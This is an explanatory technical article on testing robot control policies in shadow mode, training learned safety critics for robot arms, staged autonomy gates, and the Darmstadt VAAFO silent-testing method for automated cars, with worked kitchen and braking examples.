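# Shadow mode for robots: running a policy beside a human operator to tune a safety critic before autonomy

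## What shadow mode, a safety critic and staged autonomy are

Shadow mode is a way of testing robot control software without letting it move the robot, so its mistakes cause no harm. The software receives live camera images and joint readings and computes the action it would take next, while a human or an older, trusted controller operates the robot. A computer records both the proposed and executed actions for comparison.

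A robot that only proposes actions is of little use, so developers treat shadow mode as one step of staged autonomy, in which they gradually give the robot more authority and require a test before each increase. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. It can provide one of those tests and remain in use afterwards as a safeguard.

Suppose a person wearing a headset uses a hand controller to steer a robot arm in a kitchen, putting a pot on the stove, a carrot in the pot and the lid on top. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up, built at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The arm executes 20 actions a second, and twice a second the software computes a new plan of 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of motion. While the person holds the trigger, the arm follows the hand controller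 and the software keeps planning at the same rate. The headset shows each plan as a pair of coloured trails in the air and the computer stores it, but the arm does not carry it out. In the Karlsruhe experiments the software drives until the person steps in, whereas in this simplified example the person steers from start to finish.

### Policy, critic and threshold

The policy is the program that turns sensor readings into actions. Here it takes camera images and joint positions as input and outputs a short sequence of gripper positions.

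The safety critic takes a state of the kitchen and a candidate action and returns a risk score. A reach for the pot handle might score low normally but high when someone's fingers are resting on the lid. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure (a collision, a dropped pot, a carrot on the floor), because the score is meaningful only under that definition.

The score also has no effect until engineers set a safety threshold, the level above which the system blocks the action, replaces it or refers it to a human. The critic can then raise a false alarm by flagging an action that would have been safe, or miss a danger by passing an action that leads to a failure. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, unless the critic separates safe from unsafe actions perfectly.

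*ACRO* (2026) describes a system that monitors simulated robots and backs them out of trouble. Its designers set the threshold so that about one in five runs that would have succeeded raises an alarm. At that threshold, the alarm caught 76% of the failing runs on one benchmark and 85% on another. A single alarm is enough to flag a whole run, so the false-alarm rate would be lower if counted per action. Calibration means setting scores or thresholds so that the stated error rates match those observed. ACRO's designers could calibrate because the simulated robots had carried out their actions and every run had ended in success or failure, whereas a policy in shadow mode never reaches an outcome of its own.

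### Who drives and who watches

People often confuse shadow mode with two other ways of pairing a human with a policy, and the data differ in each case.

In shadow mode, a human operates the robot while the policy proposes actions that are not executed. At each moment, the log records the human's action, its consequence, and the action the policy proposed.

In human-gated control, the policy acts while a human watches, ready to take over. Taking over is called an intervention, or a disengagement in self-driving tests. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes storing the policy's actions and the states that follow in one dataset, and the human's actions and their results in another. Engineers can see what the policy's actions lead to until the human loses patience or nerve and takes over, but not what the policy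 would have done after that. The human must also monitor the robot constantly. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), which presents a manipulation system of this kind, lists this burden among the problems still to solve.

In robot-gated control, the policy acts and the software calls a human, who is otherwise free to do something else, when a score crosses a threshold. The human's recorded actions therefore cluster at the moments the software flagged. A mistake it failed to flag enters the record as an ordinary policy action, along with any damage that followed. Cai and colleagues show both missed and unnecessary calls in a driving simulator, using an older method that calls for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees too much about which action to take. It made no call when the car ahead turned sharply right, but it did call on a bend that the policy could already handle. Calling more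 often does not solve the problem, because *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that over-cautious calling can overwhelm the operators and add delay.

One arrangement can also run inside another. In Cai and colleagues' method, after a call for help, the policy keeps computing actions silently while the human controls the robot, and it regains control once its actions differ from the human's by less than a set amount. Jiang and colleagues train on the plans the policy produces during a takeover. They count these plans as rejected, except the last one on display when the person let go, and train the policy to prefer what the arm did instead. With five correction episodes per condition, one type of policy averaged a 70.3% success rate on real manipulation tasks, compared with 44.0% with an earlier human-gated method. The newer method also gave the operator a preview of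 the arm's motion, among other changes, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the shadow data. The labels are also uncertain, because a person who keeps hold of the trigger may not object to some of the plans on display.

The word "shadow" is used inconsistently. SAE's *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (2019) argues against a practice in which the system drives while a person in the driver's seat watches, which is human-gated control. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses the word for training in which control switches between a learner and an existing controller, so the learner is sometimes in control. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) uses it for running a frozen policy over recorded demonstrations with no robot switched on. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Chen and Yang, 2023) uses it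 for a way of choosing which driving data to collect, and credits Tesla with first proposing it for mass-produced cars. Such a system needs a trigger, which is a rule for which moments to save or upload. In the strict sense, which is narrower than most of these, the policy receives live inputs and its outputs are recorded but have no path to the motors.

### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose the policy proposes to lift the pot by its rim, but the person carries it to the stove by its handle. The log records both actions but only the outcome of the person's. It does not show whether the pot would have slipped if lifted by the rim. More logging of the same kind will not help, because the robot never executes the action the policy proposed.

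*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, calls questions about such outcomes counterfactual queries. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the question more strictly: what would the next state have been under action $a$, given that the demonstrator chose $a'$? Perhaps the person took the handle because the rim was hot, and no sensor recorded the heat. If she gripped the rim only when it was cool, the log would overstate how well gripping the rim works. In the paper's notation, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is how often state $s'$ follows action $a$ in state $s$ in the log, and $P_a(s' \mid s)$ is how often it would follow if someone imposed $a$ in state $s$. Evaluating a policy requires the second quantity, but a log supplies the first, and the two can differ when the human has hidden reasons for her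 choices.

A disagreement in a shadow log is not necessarily an error, since the rim and the handle may both be good places to grip the pot. Engineers can test the critic on the operator's own actions, whose outcomes they know. If the critic flags a reach that ended well, the flag is probably a false alarm, though the reach may have been risky and lucky. Misses are harder to count because they require failures, and a competent operator seldom drops the pot. When the policy proposes a different action from the operator's, the log shows neither false alarms nor misses. Counterfactual simulation can estimate what the proposed action would have done, but the estimate is only as good as the simulator.

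### Open loop, closed loop and distribution shift

Shadow mode is an open-loop test, meaning that the policy's outputs do not affect what it sees next, as they would in a closed-loop test. The policy's mistakes do not accumulate, because each new image shows the arm where the human operator put it. *WorldToken* (2026) explains that accurate imitation on recorded data does not guarantee success, because when the policy controls the robot, a small error in one action changes the later images, the positions of objects and the contacts between them. Practitioners in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) describe a related problem with cars, where it is hard to measure how a perception error affects downstream modules without feedback.

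A policy can have low error on recorded demonstrations and still fail on a real robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the error of several policies on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 attempts by a real arm to put a ball in a basket. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its rest pose. The demonstrations could not contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved. A live shadow run would probably hide it too. The policy would propose staying still and the log would show a brief disagreement, but the operator would then move the arm, and the policy would receive observations of a task already under way.

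Cowling's study covers one task on one low-cost arm, and part of the reversed ranking arises because it scores some policies over longer stretches of motion than others. Open-loop error can still be useful. Among the attempts in which the arm started, one policy's error tracked success closely, with a rank correlation of −0.81. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* reports a more favourable result, in which a single control gain calculated from recorded demonstrations alone was within 0.05 of the value from closed-loop runs. However, a single number summarising a policy's effort is much easier to recover than its success rate.

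People also react to robots, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is missing in shadow mode, because a silent policy gives the human nothing to react to. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) took household-assistance methods that had looked strong on static data and tested them with a simulated resident who adapts to the robot. The methods performed far worse, and some made more work than they saved. A language model played the resident, so the size of the effect in a real home is uncertain.

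Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the recorded data and those the robot meets when it acts. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists it as a key challenge for any method that learns from a fixed dataset, since the policy may reach combinations of state and action that the data barely cover. It also affects the critic. If the critic's training data came from a careful person, they contain few examples of pots on the edge of the stove, so its scores are least reliable when the policy strays into such situations, which is when they are needed.

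### The ladder

Developers respond by first letting the policy act where failure would do little harm, then moving to settings where it would do more. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook whose deployment examples come mainly from communication networks and drones, describes one such sequence: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the actual system), shadow mode beside the production controller, a limited release, and full release only after tests of monitoring and rollback. With robots and cars, developers can add supervised operation after shadow mode because a person can take over the controls.

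| Step | Who moves the robot | What the step is meant to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nobody | Policies that cannot reproduce recorded behaviour | Failures absent from the recordings |
| Simulation | The policy, in software | Errors that compound; collisions in staged emergencies | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Shadow mode | A human or an older controller | Faults that only live sensors expose; a critic that raises constant alarms | Outcomes of actions the robot did not execute |
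| Supervised operation | The policy, with a human ready to take over | Failures that grow out of the policy's own actions on the real machine | Rare events; behaviour with nobody watching |
| Limited release | The policy, in a few places or tasks | Problems that the supervisor had been covering up | Conditions outside those places and tasks |
| Full release | The policy | Nothing further; monitoring and rollback have to catch the rest | Failures too rare for any earlier step |

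A policy must pass a gate before it moves from one step to the next. *ROBOGATE* (2026) requires a grasping policy to meet five conditions, including a grasp success rate of at least 92%, a drop rate of at most 3% and no collisions. Having no collisions is stronger evidence of safety after ten thousand runs than after fifty. For the gate after shadow mode, Bista suggests in one worked example that the risk score stay below a threshold for 48 hours of replayed data. That score is a model's prediction for actions the system never took, so the gate depends on the critic being right about outcomes that nobody observed.

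Supervised operation produces the first real outcomes and a popular statistic, the intervention rate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as the share of time steps with an active intervention, including the robot's own stops and calls for help, averaged over runs. The rate is very sensitive to the choice of threshold, and engineers can halve the calls for help by raising the threshold without changing the policy. Koopman and Osyk argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a supervisor's job gets harder as the system improves, because human performance depends on how often the machine fails. If they are right, supervision is weakest late in testing, when failures have become rare and developers are most inclined to move to the next stage.

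## Learned safety critics on robot arms

A safety critic learns from recorded steps, each containing a state, the action the robot took, the next state and a label $c$, which is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. A collision detector can supply the label, but only after a collision. Through training, the critic learns to predict failure from the earlier actions that led to it.

### The discounted failure probability

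The usual quantity to learn is a discounted probability of failure. For a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, with policy $\pi$ choosing every action after that, it is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,c_{t'}\;\middle|\;s_t,a_t\right].$$

A run ends at its first failure, so at most one term of the sum is nonzero. The discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a failure $k$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 1$, the score would be the probability that the robot ever fails. The superscript $\pi$ shows that the score depends on the policy, because the same action can be safe or dangerous depending on what comes after it.

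Since most recordings stop well before every consequence has played out, engineers train the critic on a recursive form, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

If the robot has already failed, the score is 1. Otherwise, it is the expected score one step later, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. The critic is a neural network, and training moves its output for each recorded step towards this value, using a slightly older copy of the network to estimate the next step's score. Over many passes through the data, high scores spread from failures back to the steps before them.

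The rule for using the score is short. The robot may execute $a_t$ only if $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the safety threshold.

Take the pot from the kitchen example. The policy proposes to lift it by the rim, carry it to the stove and lower it, and failure means a dropped pot. Suppose the lift leaves the grip loose 40% of the time, and that a firm grip never fails. With a loose grip the pot falls during the carry half the time. If it survives the carry, it falls while the arm lowers it 20% of the time. Let $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the default values in the experiments of Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. A dropped pot scores 1 and a safe one 0, so the calculation runs from the last action to the first:

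$$Q(\text{lower})=0.7\times 0.2=0.14$$

$$Q(\text{carry})=0.7\times(0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.14)=0.399$$

$$Q(\text{lift})=0.7\times(0.4\times 0.399+0.6\times 0)\approx 0.112$$

The lift scores just over 0.1, so the rule blocks it.

The true chance of a dropped pot in this example is $0.4\times(0.5+0.5\times0.2)=0.24$, more than twice the score. A threshold of 0.1 therefore does not limit the chance of failure to one in ten. Discounting also limits how far ahead the critic can flag a failure. A failure certain to happen in seven steps scores $0.7^7\approx0.08$, so the action passes. On an arm that executes 20 actions a second, like the one in Karlsruhe, seven steps take about a third of a second.

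### Failing first where it is cheap

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error for a reward, and its errors can do harm. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore split the learning into two phases. In the first, the policy practises an easier task in a setting where failures do no harm, and the critic learns from those failures. In the second, the policy learns a harder task while the critic filters its actions. The software samples several candidate actions, discards those the critic scores above the threshold and picks among the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest score.

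All three test problems were simulated. In one, a point had to cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. In another, a four-legged robot trained at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4 without falling. The third, which was the closest to arm work, required a five-fingered hand to turn a cube without dropping it.

The examples of failure came from the policy's own practice. The software chose actions that scored just below the threshold, because those are the most informative about where the boundary lies. The researchers also tuned the threshold and discount during practice, because they considered it unsafe to tune them on the target task. In the lava problem, the point took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

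While learning the harder task with the critic, the point fell in about 1% of attempts and the walking robot in about 5%, roughly a third of the rate without a critic. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but it turned the cube less well than with an unfiltered policy because the critic had become too cautious for the new task.

The paper proves that the filtered policy's discounted failure probability stays below $\varepsilon$ under strong assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues state they do not rely on in the experiments. The critic must be exactly right, its training data must cover everything the robot later meets, and the robot must have a safe way to continue from every safe state. Any transition into failure must also have a probability of either zero or more than $\varepsilon$. At a threshold of 0.1, the proof therefore does not cover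 a pot that slips one time in fifty, the sort of accident engineers would most want a guarantee against.

### A second policy for getting out of trouble

Blocking an action doesn't determine what the robot should do instead. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a second policy for this. The task policy pursues the goal and ignores safety. When the critic scores its proposed action above the threshold, a recovery policy trained only to lower the critic's score acts instead. The task policy regains control once its proposals pass again.

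Before the task policy took its first step, the team pre-trained the critic on examples of failure, most of them caused deliberately. For the navigation tasks, a simple program steered the robot into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated gripper had to pull a red block from among others without toppling any. There, a controller guided the gripper to the block, with noise added near the block to make accidents likely. This produced 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained a failure. The method did much worse without this pre-training, but on the block task 1,000 steps worked nearly as well as 20,000.

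The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate and expensive arms. Guided by a small overhead image, it had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The critic started from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of them with failures. The failure labels came from a neural network that estimated from the arm's own readings whether it had hit something.

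Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to failures during learning, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Their method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the real arm, where they ran each method three times. They tuned the threshold (0.05 to 0.35) and discount (0.5 to 0.85) separately for each task to maximize this ratio. This kind of tuning requires runs in which the robot acts and sometimes fails, so it can't be used to set a threshold before the robot has acted, and it doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate.

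The researchers also could not keep raising the discount to get earlier warnings. When they mapped the critic's scores in the navigation tasks, too high a discount spread the predicted risk across the whole map, making safe places hard to tell from unsafe ones.

They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a failure happened. If it was, the critic had raised an alarm, perhaps too late, and the recovery failed; otherwise, the critic had not flagged the danger. They tried two kinds of recovery policy, one that reacts directly and one that plans with a learned dynamics model.

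| Task | Failures with a reactive recovery policy already in control | Failures with a planning recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|---|
| Block extraction (simulated) | 95% | 98% |
| Maze (simulated) | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images (simulated) | 72% | 58% |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle (simulated) | 55% | 27% |
| Obstacle avoidance from camera images (real arm) | 0% | not run |

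Thananjeyan and colleagues find the simulated results in the upper rows encouraging, since a critic that predicts a failure could trigger a request for human help even where the recovery policy cannot prevent it. The bottom row, which covers the only physical robot in the table, is much less encouraging because the critic missed every recorded failure. Three runs on one task are too few to establish how critics behave on hardware, but the simulated results are a poor basis for expecting a critic to detect failures there in time.

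### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, guard against misses on unfamiliar actions by training the critic to overestimate. They add a term to the usual error, so that training minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right].$$

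Here $D$ is the recorded data and $y$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The first part lowers the scores of actions in the recording and raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose. These effects cancel where the two agree, but if the policy would choose an action that isn't in the recording, that action's score rises by an amount that depends on $\alpha$.

The software also resets the threshold after each batch of runs. The new threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the failure rate the designers will tolerate and $\hat V$ is the rate in the previous batch, so more failures make the filter stricter. If $\hat V$ exceeds $\chi$, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can fall below it, so the software chooses the lowest-scoring action it has sampled.

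In five simulated tasks, two of them with a robot arm pushing a block, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, and its policies learned the tasks about as well. Stricter safety limits slowed learning. Failures continued even with $\chi$ set to zero, mainly early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attributed to the critic's errors before it had enough data. Making the critic deliberately pessimistic cannot help much until it has learned to recognize failure at least roughly.

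In a shadow log, this kind of critic would tend to score the policy's proposals higher the more they differed from what the operator did, so it would raise more false alarms whenever the policy found another good way to hold the pot.

### Critics for policies that are already finished

The 2020 methods train the policy and the critic together. A company about to run a shadow test usually has a finished policy, perhaps bought from someone else, and wants to know whether a critic can guard it. Chen and Nan (2026) study this case in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. They freeze the policy and put a separate module between it and the robot.

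The critic estimates the risk of a collision and a running penalty for being in danger, which rises as the robot gets close to an obstacle, moves towards it, or is about to enter a warning zone around it. If both are low, the module accepts the policy's action. If the risk is moderate, it searches for an action with a lower score and uses that, provided it is close to the original. A recovery policy takes over only when the collision risk is high and the robot is very close to something. The small, early corrections are meant to avoid these takeovers.

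Chen and Nan tested the module in simulation only. When a simulated arm reached past an obstacle, collisions fell from 70% of 100 attempts to zero, and every attempt still reached its target. When an arm moved an object over a wall, collision-free runs rose from 9 to 130 out of 150, and task success rose from 90% to 95%. Maze navigation improved less, with collisions falling from 59% to 29% of runs in a medium-sized maze and from 65% to 41% in a large one.

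These policies were bad at avoiding obstacles. One hit the wall in 141 of 150 runs, which left the critic many errors to prevent. A policy good enough for shadow mode would make fewer errors, so false alarms would matter more. In the reaching task, the average closest approach with the guardrail was 13.2 mm, which is below the thesis's collision threshold of 20 mm. The reported zero collisions must therefore be based on some other measure of distance or collision, probably actual contact. Anyone who wanted to use the threshold on a real arm would need to know which measure it was.

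*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), from the Chinese robotics company Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology, describes a system that gives the learned part less authority. A policy and other planners propose 8 or 16 short action sequences. A learned model predicts what each would lead to over half a second, one second and two seconds, as compact internal codes instead of video. Other networks turn those predictions into estimates of progress, collision, getting stuck and outright failure, which the system uses to rank the candidates.

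A fixed program, which Zhong and colleagues call a shield, then checks each candidate against the robot's geometry, joint limits and braking distance and rejects any that break a rule. The learned scores can reorder the candidates that pass but can never admit one that fails. If nothing passes, the robot stops, backs up, looks for new candidates or calls a human, in that order. The shield guarantees only that the robot obeys the shield's rules, and Zhong and colleagues say this does not cover unexpected loads or sensor blind spots. It also would not cover a loosely held pot unless someone had written a rule about grip.

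In simulated household tasks, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the shield alone across 600 episodes. Its 3-point lead over a system that used only the learned ranking could be chance. The miss rate for predicted collisions fell from 21% to 14%, but this improvement is hard to interpret because the paper says it holds "at matched recall". Recall ordinarily means the share of collisions caught, which is one minus the miss rate, so systems with the same recall would also have the same miss rate. A separate training term cut the calibration error to less than a third of its previous value without making the predictions any worse at telling safe from unsafe.

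*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, examines how far checkers like these can be trusted. It compares the methods by availability, meaning how easily, early and often they can give verdicts, and by credibility, meaning how much we can infer about the task from a good score. Across the field, credibility falls as availability rises. Human judgement is close to what people want from the robot but takes a lot of effort to collect. Written rules can be rigorous, but only as far as the sensors and the assumed physics are right. A learned checker can easily give a verdict at every step, but its credibility depends on its accuracy, its calibration and how well it generalises beyond its training data.

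By that account, the division of labour in Zhong and colleagues' system is sensible, and the Chalmers design requires more of its critic. Searching for an action with a lower score can find one that is safer, or one that the critic wrongly scores as safe. Wan and colleagues list three ways researchers test a checker: its agreement with human labels, the quality of the policies trained on it, and its behaviour under this kind of search. A critic that does well on a fixed set of recordings has passed only the easiest of these tests.

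### The risk of an action depends on who acts next

The Bellman equation contains the next action, $a_{t+1}$. In a shadow log, the human chose that action, so a critic trained on the unmodified log learns the risk of taking an action and then letting the human carry on.

This can change the score a great deal. Suppose the operator in the kitchen also lifts the pot by the rim and also gets a loose grip 40% of the time. She feels it wobble and puts the pot straight back down, dropping it only one time in ten. The scores become

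$$Q(\text{put down})=0.7\times0.1=0.07$$

$$Q(\text{lift})=0.7\times0.4\times0.07\approx0.020.$$

The same lift scored 0.112 when the policy was going to continue to the stove. The threshold of 0.1 blocks that lift but allows this one, so the critic would approve a lift by a robot whose policy doesn't account for the need to put the pot down again.

Srinivasan and colleagues faced the opposite form of the same problem. Their data included clumsy behaviour from early in training, so a cautious action could look dangerous because reckless ones had followed it. They therefore trained the critic on recent behaviour that the critic itself had filtered, so that what followed an action resembled what would follow it in use. As a compromise, they still drew the next action from the unfiltered policy when computing the right-hand side of the equation, because the critic was so pessimistic early in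 training that it rejected nearly everything.

An engineer could replace the human's action after the lift in the equation with the policy's proposal from the shadow log. The critic would then have to estimate the risk of carrying a loosely held pot to the stove. If the operator always put the pot down, the log contains no outcome for carrying it, so the estimate would be a guess.

Thananjeyan and colleagues use a similar-looking method that is easy to misapply. When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, they record the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, their task policy rarely succeeded. The relabelling works because the recovery policy will keep overriding such proposals, so proposing the action does lead to the recorded outcome. Relabelling a shadow log in the same way would credit the policy with the operator's skill, which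 would be accurate only while she remained at the controls.

A critic trained on human control can still be useful. During supervised operation, a person who is watching closely may take over soon after a bad action, so the critic's risk estimate, which assumes human control after the action, is roughly right. The estimate is too low when she reacts slowly, and even more so when she leaves. Moving a robot from supervised to unsupervised operation therefore changes the meaning of the critic's score, even if the critic and policy stay the same, and the old threshold needs to be checked again.

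### Careful operators leave few failures to learn from

If the operators never drop a pot, every label in the log is 0, and a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation by scoring every action 0. That critic never raises an alarm. The conservative version avoids this because its extra term raises the scores of unfamiliar actions. But with no failures in the log, its scores measure little more than how far the policy departs from the operator, which can be read from the log without a critic.

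The situation is nearly as bad with competent operators, because they rarely fail. The simulated block task had 363 failure steps to learn from. If an operator dropped one pot in 200, collecting 363 separate drops would take about 72,600 lifts. Fewer drops might be enough, since 1,000 recorded steps worked nearly as well as 20,000. A 1,000-step sample would contain about 18 failures if the proportion stayed the same, but collecting 18 drops would still take about 3,600 lifts. People also drop pots for different reasons than a policy does, such as tiredness, so their drops would be the wrong kind of failure to learn from.

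The 2020 critics learned from practice failures and staged collisions instead. Chen and Nan mixed ordinary task runs with random, avoiding and collision-seeking ones because, they explained, a competent policy may avoid many of the dangerous states a critic has to recognize. Thananjeyan's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (2022), includes the recovery method and adds a follow-up called MESA, which learns a critic on other tasks and adapts it to the new one.

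Each of these has a drawback. Collisions can be staged with a printed obstacle but not with a person's hand. Simulated collisions are easy to produce but inherit the simulator's errors, and a critic trained on another task may not detect failures in this one. Near misses are easier to collect, and an operator's log should contain many of them. Chen and Nan's second output is trained on something similar, because a robot that passes close to a wall without touching it still produces a useful label. But the method needs a measurable distance to the failure. For a wall, that is the gap in millimetres, but for a pot slipping out of a loose grip there may be nothing to measure unless the gripper has touch sensing.

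## Silent testing at Darmstadt: a virtual car beside the human driver

Failures are rarer on the road than in the kitchen. Most people never have a fatal crash in a lifetime of driving, so an automated car must be driven a very long way before crash counts can show that it is as safe as a human driver. *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (Wachenfeld, 2017), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, models accidents as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a steady average rate. With this model, the required distance can be calculated in a few lines.

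Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every $D$ kilometres on average. An equally safe car has probability $e^{-d/D}$ of driving $d$ kilometres without a fatal crash, which drops to 5% at $d=D\ln 20\approx 3D$. If $D$ is 200 million km, a figure chosen for illustration, the car has to drive about 600 million km without a fatal crash before its makers can claim with 95% confidence that it is safer than a human.

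Even a car twice as safe as a human would probably fail that test, because it would average 1.5 fatal crashes over the distance. A fairer test would run for about 2.1 billion km. A car only as safe as a human would have five or fewer fatal crashes over that distance just 5% of the time, and the safer car would average about five. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) also puts the requirement in the billions of kilometres. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimates that traditional testing would take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles, to cover the full range of situations.

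Wachenfeld concluded that nobody could afford such a proof before automated cars were in mass use. He also wrote that if automated cars drove about as safely as novice drivers, nobody could demonstrate that traffic had become less safe.

Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, a professor at Darmstadt, proposed Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), a way to gather evidence from ordinary driving in the meantime. Wang (2021) developed and implemented it in a later Darmstadt thesis, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*.

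### A car that drives in software

In VAAFO, as in ordinary shadow mode, a human or an older automated system drives the real car. VAAFO adds a simulated car that carries out the decisions of the software under test. When the software brakes, the virtual car slows and falls behind the real one, and the software makes its next decision from there.

This closes part of the loop that shadow mode leaves open, since the software's errors now affect the situation it faces next. It also makes the two cars drift apart. If the virtual car slows at 3 m/s² while the real one holds its speed, it is 1.5 m behind after one second, 6 m after two and 37.5 m after five. The sensors are still on the real car, so their measurements are wrong for the virtual one.

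Wang's system therefore transforms the detected objects into the virtual car's coordinates. On a flat road the geometry is

$$p_v=R(\theta_v)^{-1}\left[x_r+R(\theta_r)\,p_r-x_v\right].$$

Here $p_r$ is an object's position measured from the real car, and $p_v$ is its position relative to the virtual car. The two cars are at $x_r$ and $x_v$ with headings $\theta_r$ and $\theta_v$, and $R(\theta)$ is a rotation by $\theta$. On a straight road the rotations cancel, so a lorry 40 m ahead of the real car is 46 m ahead of a virtual car that has fallen 6 m behind.

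The transformation can only move what the sensors detected. If a parked van hides a child from the real car, the child is missing from the virtual world too, even if the virtual car is far enough ahead to see past the van. Weber and colleagues list this dependence on one car's sensors as a weakness of the method that remains even after correction.

The further apart the cars are, the less the real car's surroundings resemble what the virtual car would have met. Each virtual car therefore has a limited lifetime, and another parameter, the birth cycle, sets how often a new one starts. With an illustrative lifetime of five seconds and birth cycle of one second, five virtual cars of different ages run at once. A short lifetime keeps them close to the real car but ends each test before a slow mistake can develop, such as a lane change that goes wrong after eight seconds.

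Most of these short runs are uneventful. In an earlier description of VAAFO by Wang and Winner, summarised by Weber and colleagues, the software filters them in stages. It first compares the paths of the real and virtual cars and keeps a run only if they differ by more than a set distance. It then corrects the record of the surroundings, either during the drive or afterwards, because a perception error rather than a bad decision may have caused the difference. For instance, a camera might report an obstacle at 80 m that turns out at 30 m to be a patch of tar. The remaining runs are then selected for the database based on an assessment of how dangerous each one was.

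For that assessment Wang developed a criticality index, a number that rises as a situation gets closer to a crash. A trigger fires when the situation looks critical enough to record. The index does much the same job as the learned critic on a robot arm, but engineers can calculate this kind of index from distances, speeds and accelerations, so they don't need real failures to train it. On his project page, *Verification and validation*, Wang objects that existing measures either work only after the event or cover only dangers directly ahead and behind. He proposes one that uses acceleration and allows for various evasive manoeuvres.

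A trigger usually fires a few seconds after its cause, so the computer continuously records data in a ring buffer, a block of memory where new data overwrites the oldest. When a trigger fires, the computer can copy the last few seconds to permanent storage, together with the seconds that follow.

### A collision that may be an artefact

In an invented example, two cars travel along a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the second 30 m behind the first. A human drives the first car, and the software drives a virtual copy of it. Some way ahead, a lorry's brake lights come on. The virtual car brakes at once, at 4 m/s². The human brakes equally hard two seconds later, and the driver behind does the same one second after that. The two real cars stop with 10 m between them.

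In the virtual world, the following car moves exactly as it did on the real road, because its positions come from the real car's sensors. It starts braking three seconds after the virtual car does. A simple criticality index is the deceleration the following car needs to avoid a collision if the car in front holds its current speed. This equals the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap.

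| Seconds after the virtual car brakes | Virtual car's speed (m/s) | Following car's speed (m/s) | Gap in the virtual world (m) | Gap on the real road (m) | Index (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 28 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 24 | collision |

If the trigger is set at 3 m/s², it fires after about 2.5 seconds, and the ring buffer saves what looks like a rear-end collision at a closing speed of 43 km/h.

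But the driver behind never saw the virtual car's brake lights, so the simulation in effect gave that driver a reaction time of three seconds. When both cars brake equally hard, the one behind stops in time as long as its driver reacts within 30/20 = 1.5 seconds. If the driver had reacted to the virtual car's brake lights after one second, as with the real car's, the cars would have stopped 10 m apart, just as the real ones did.

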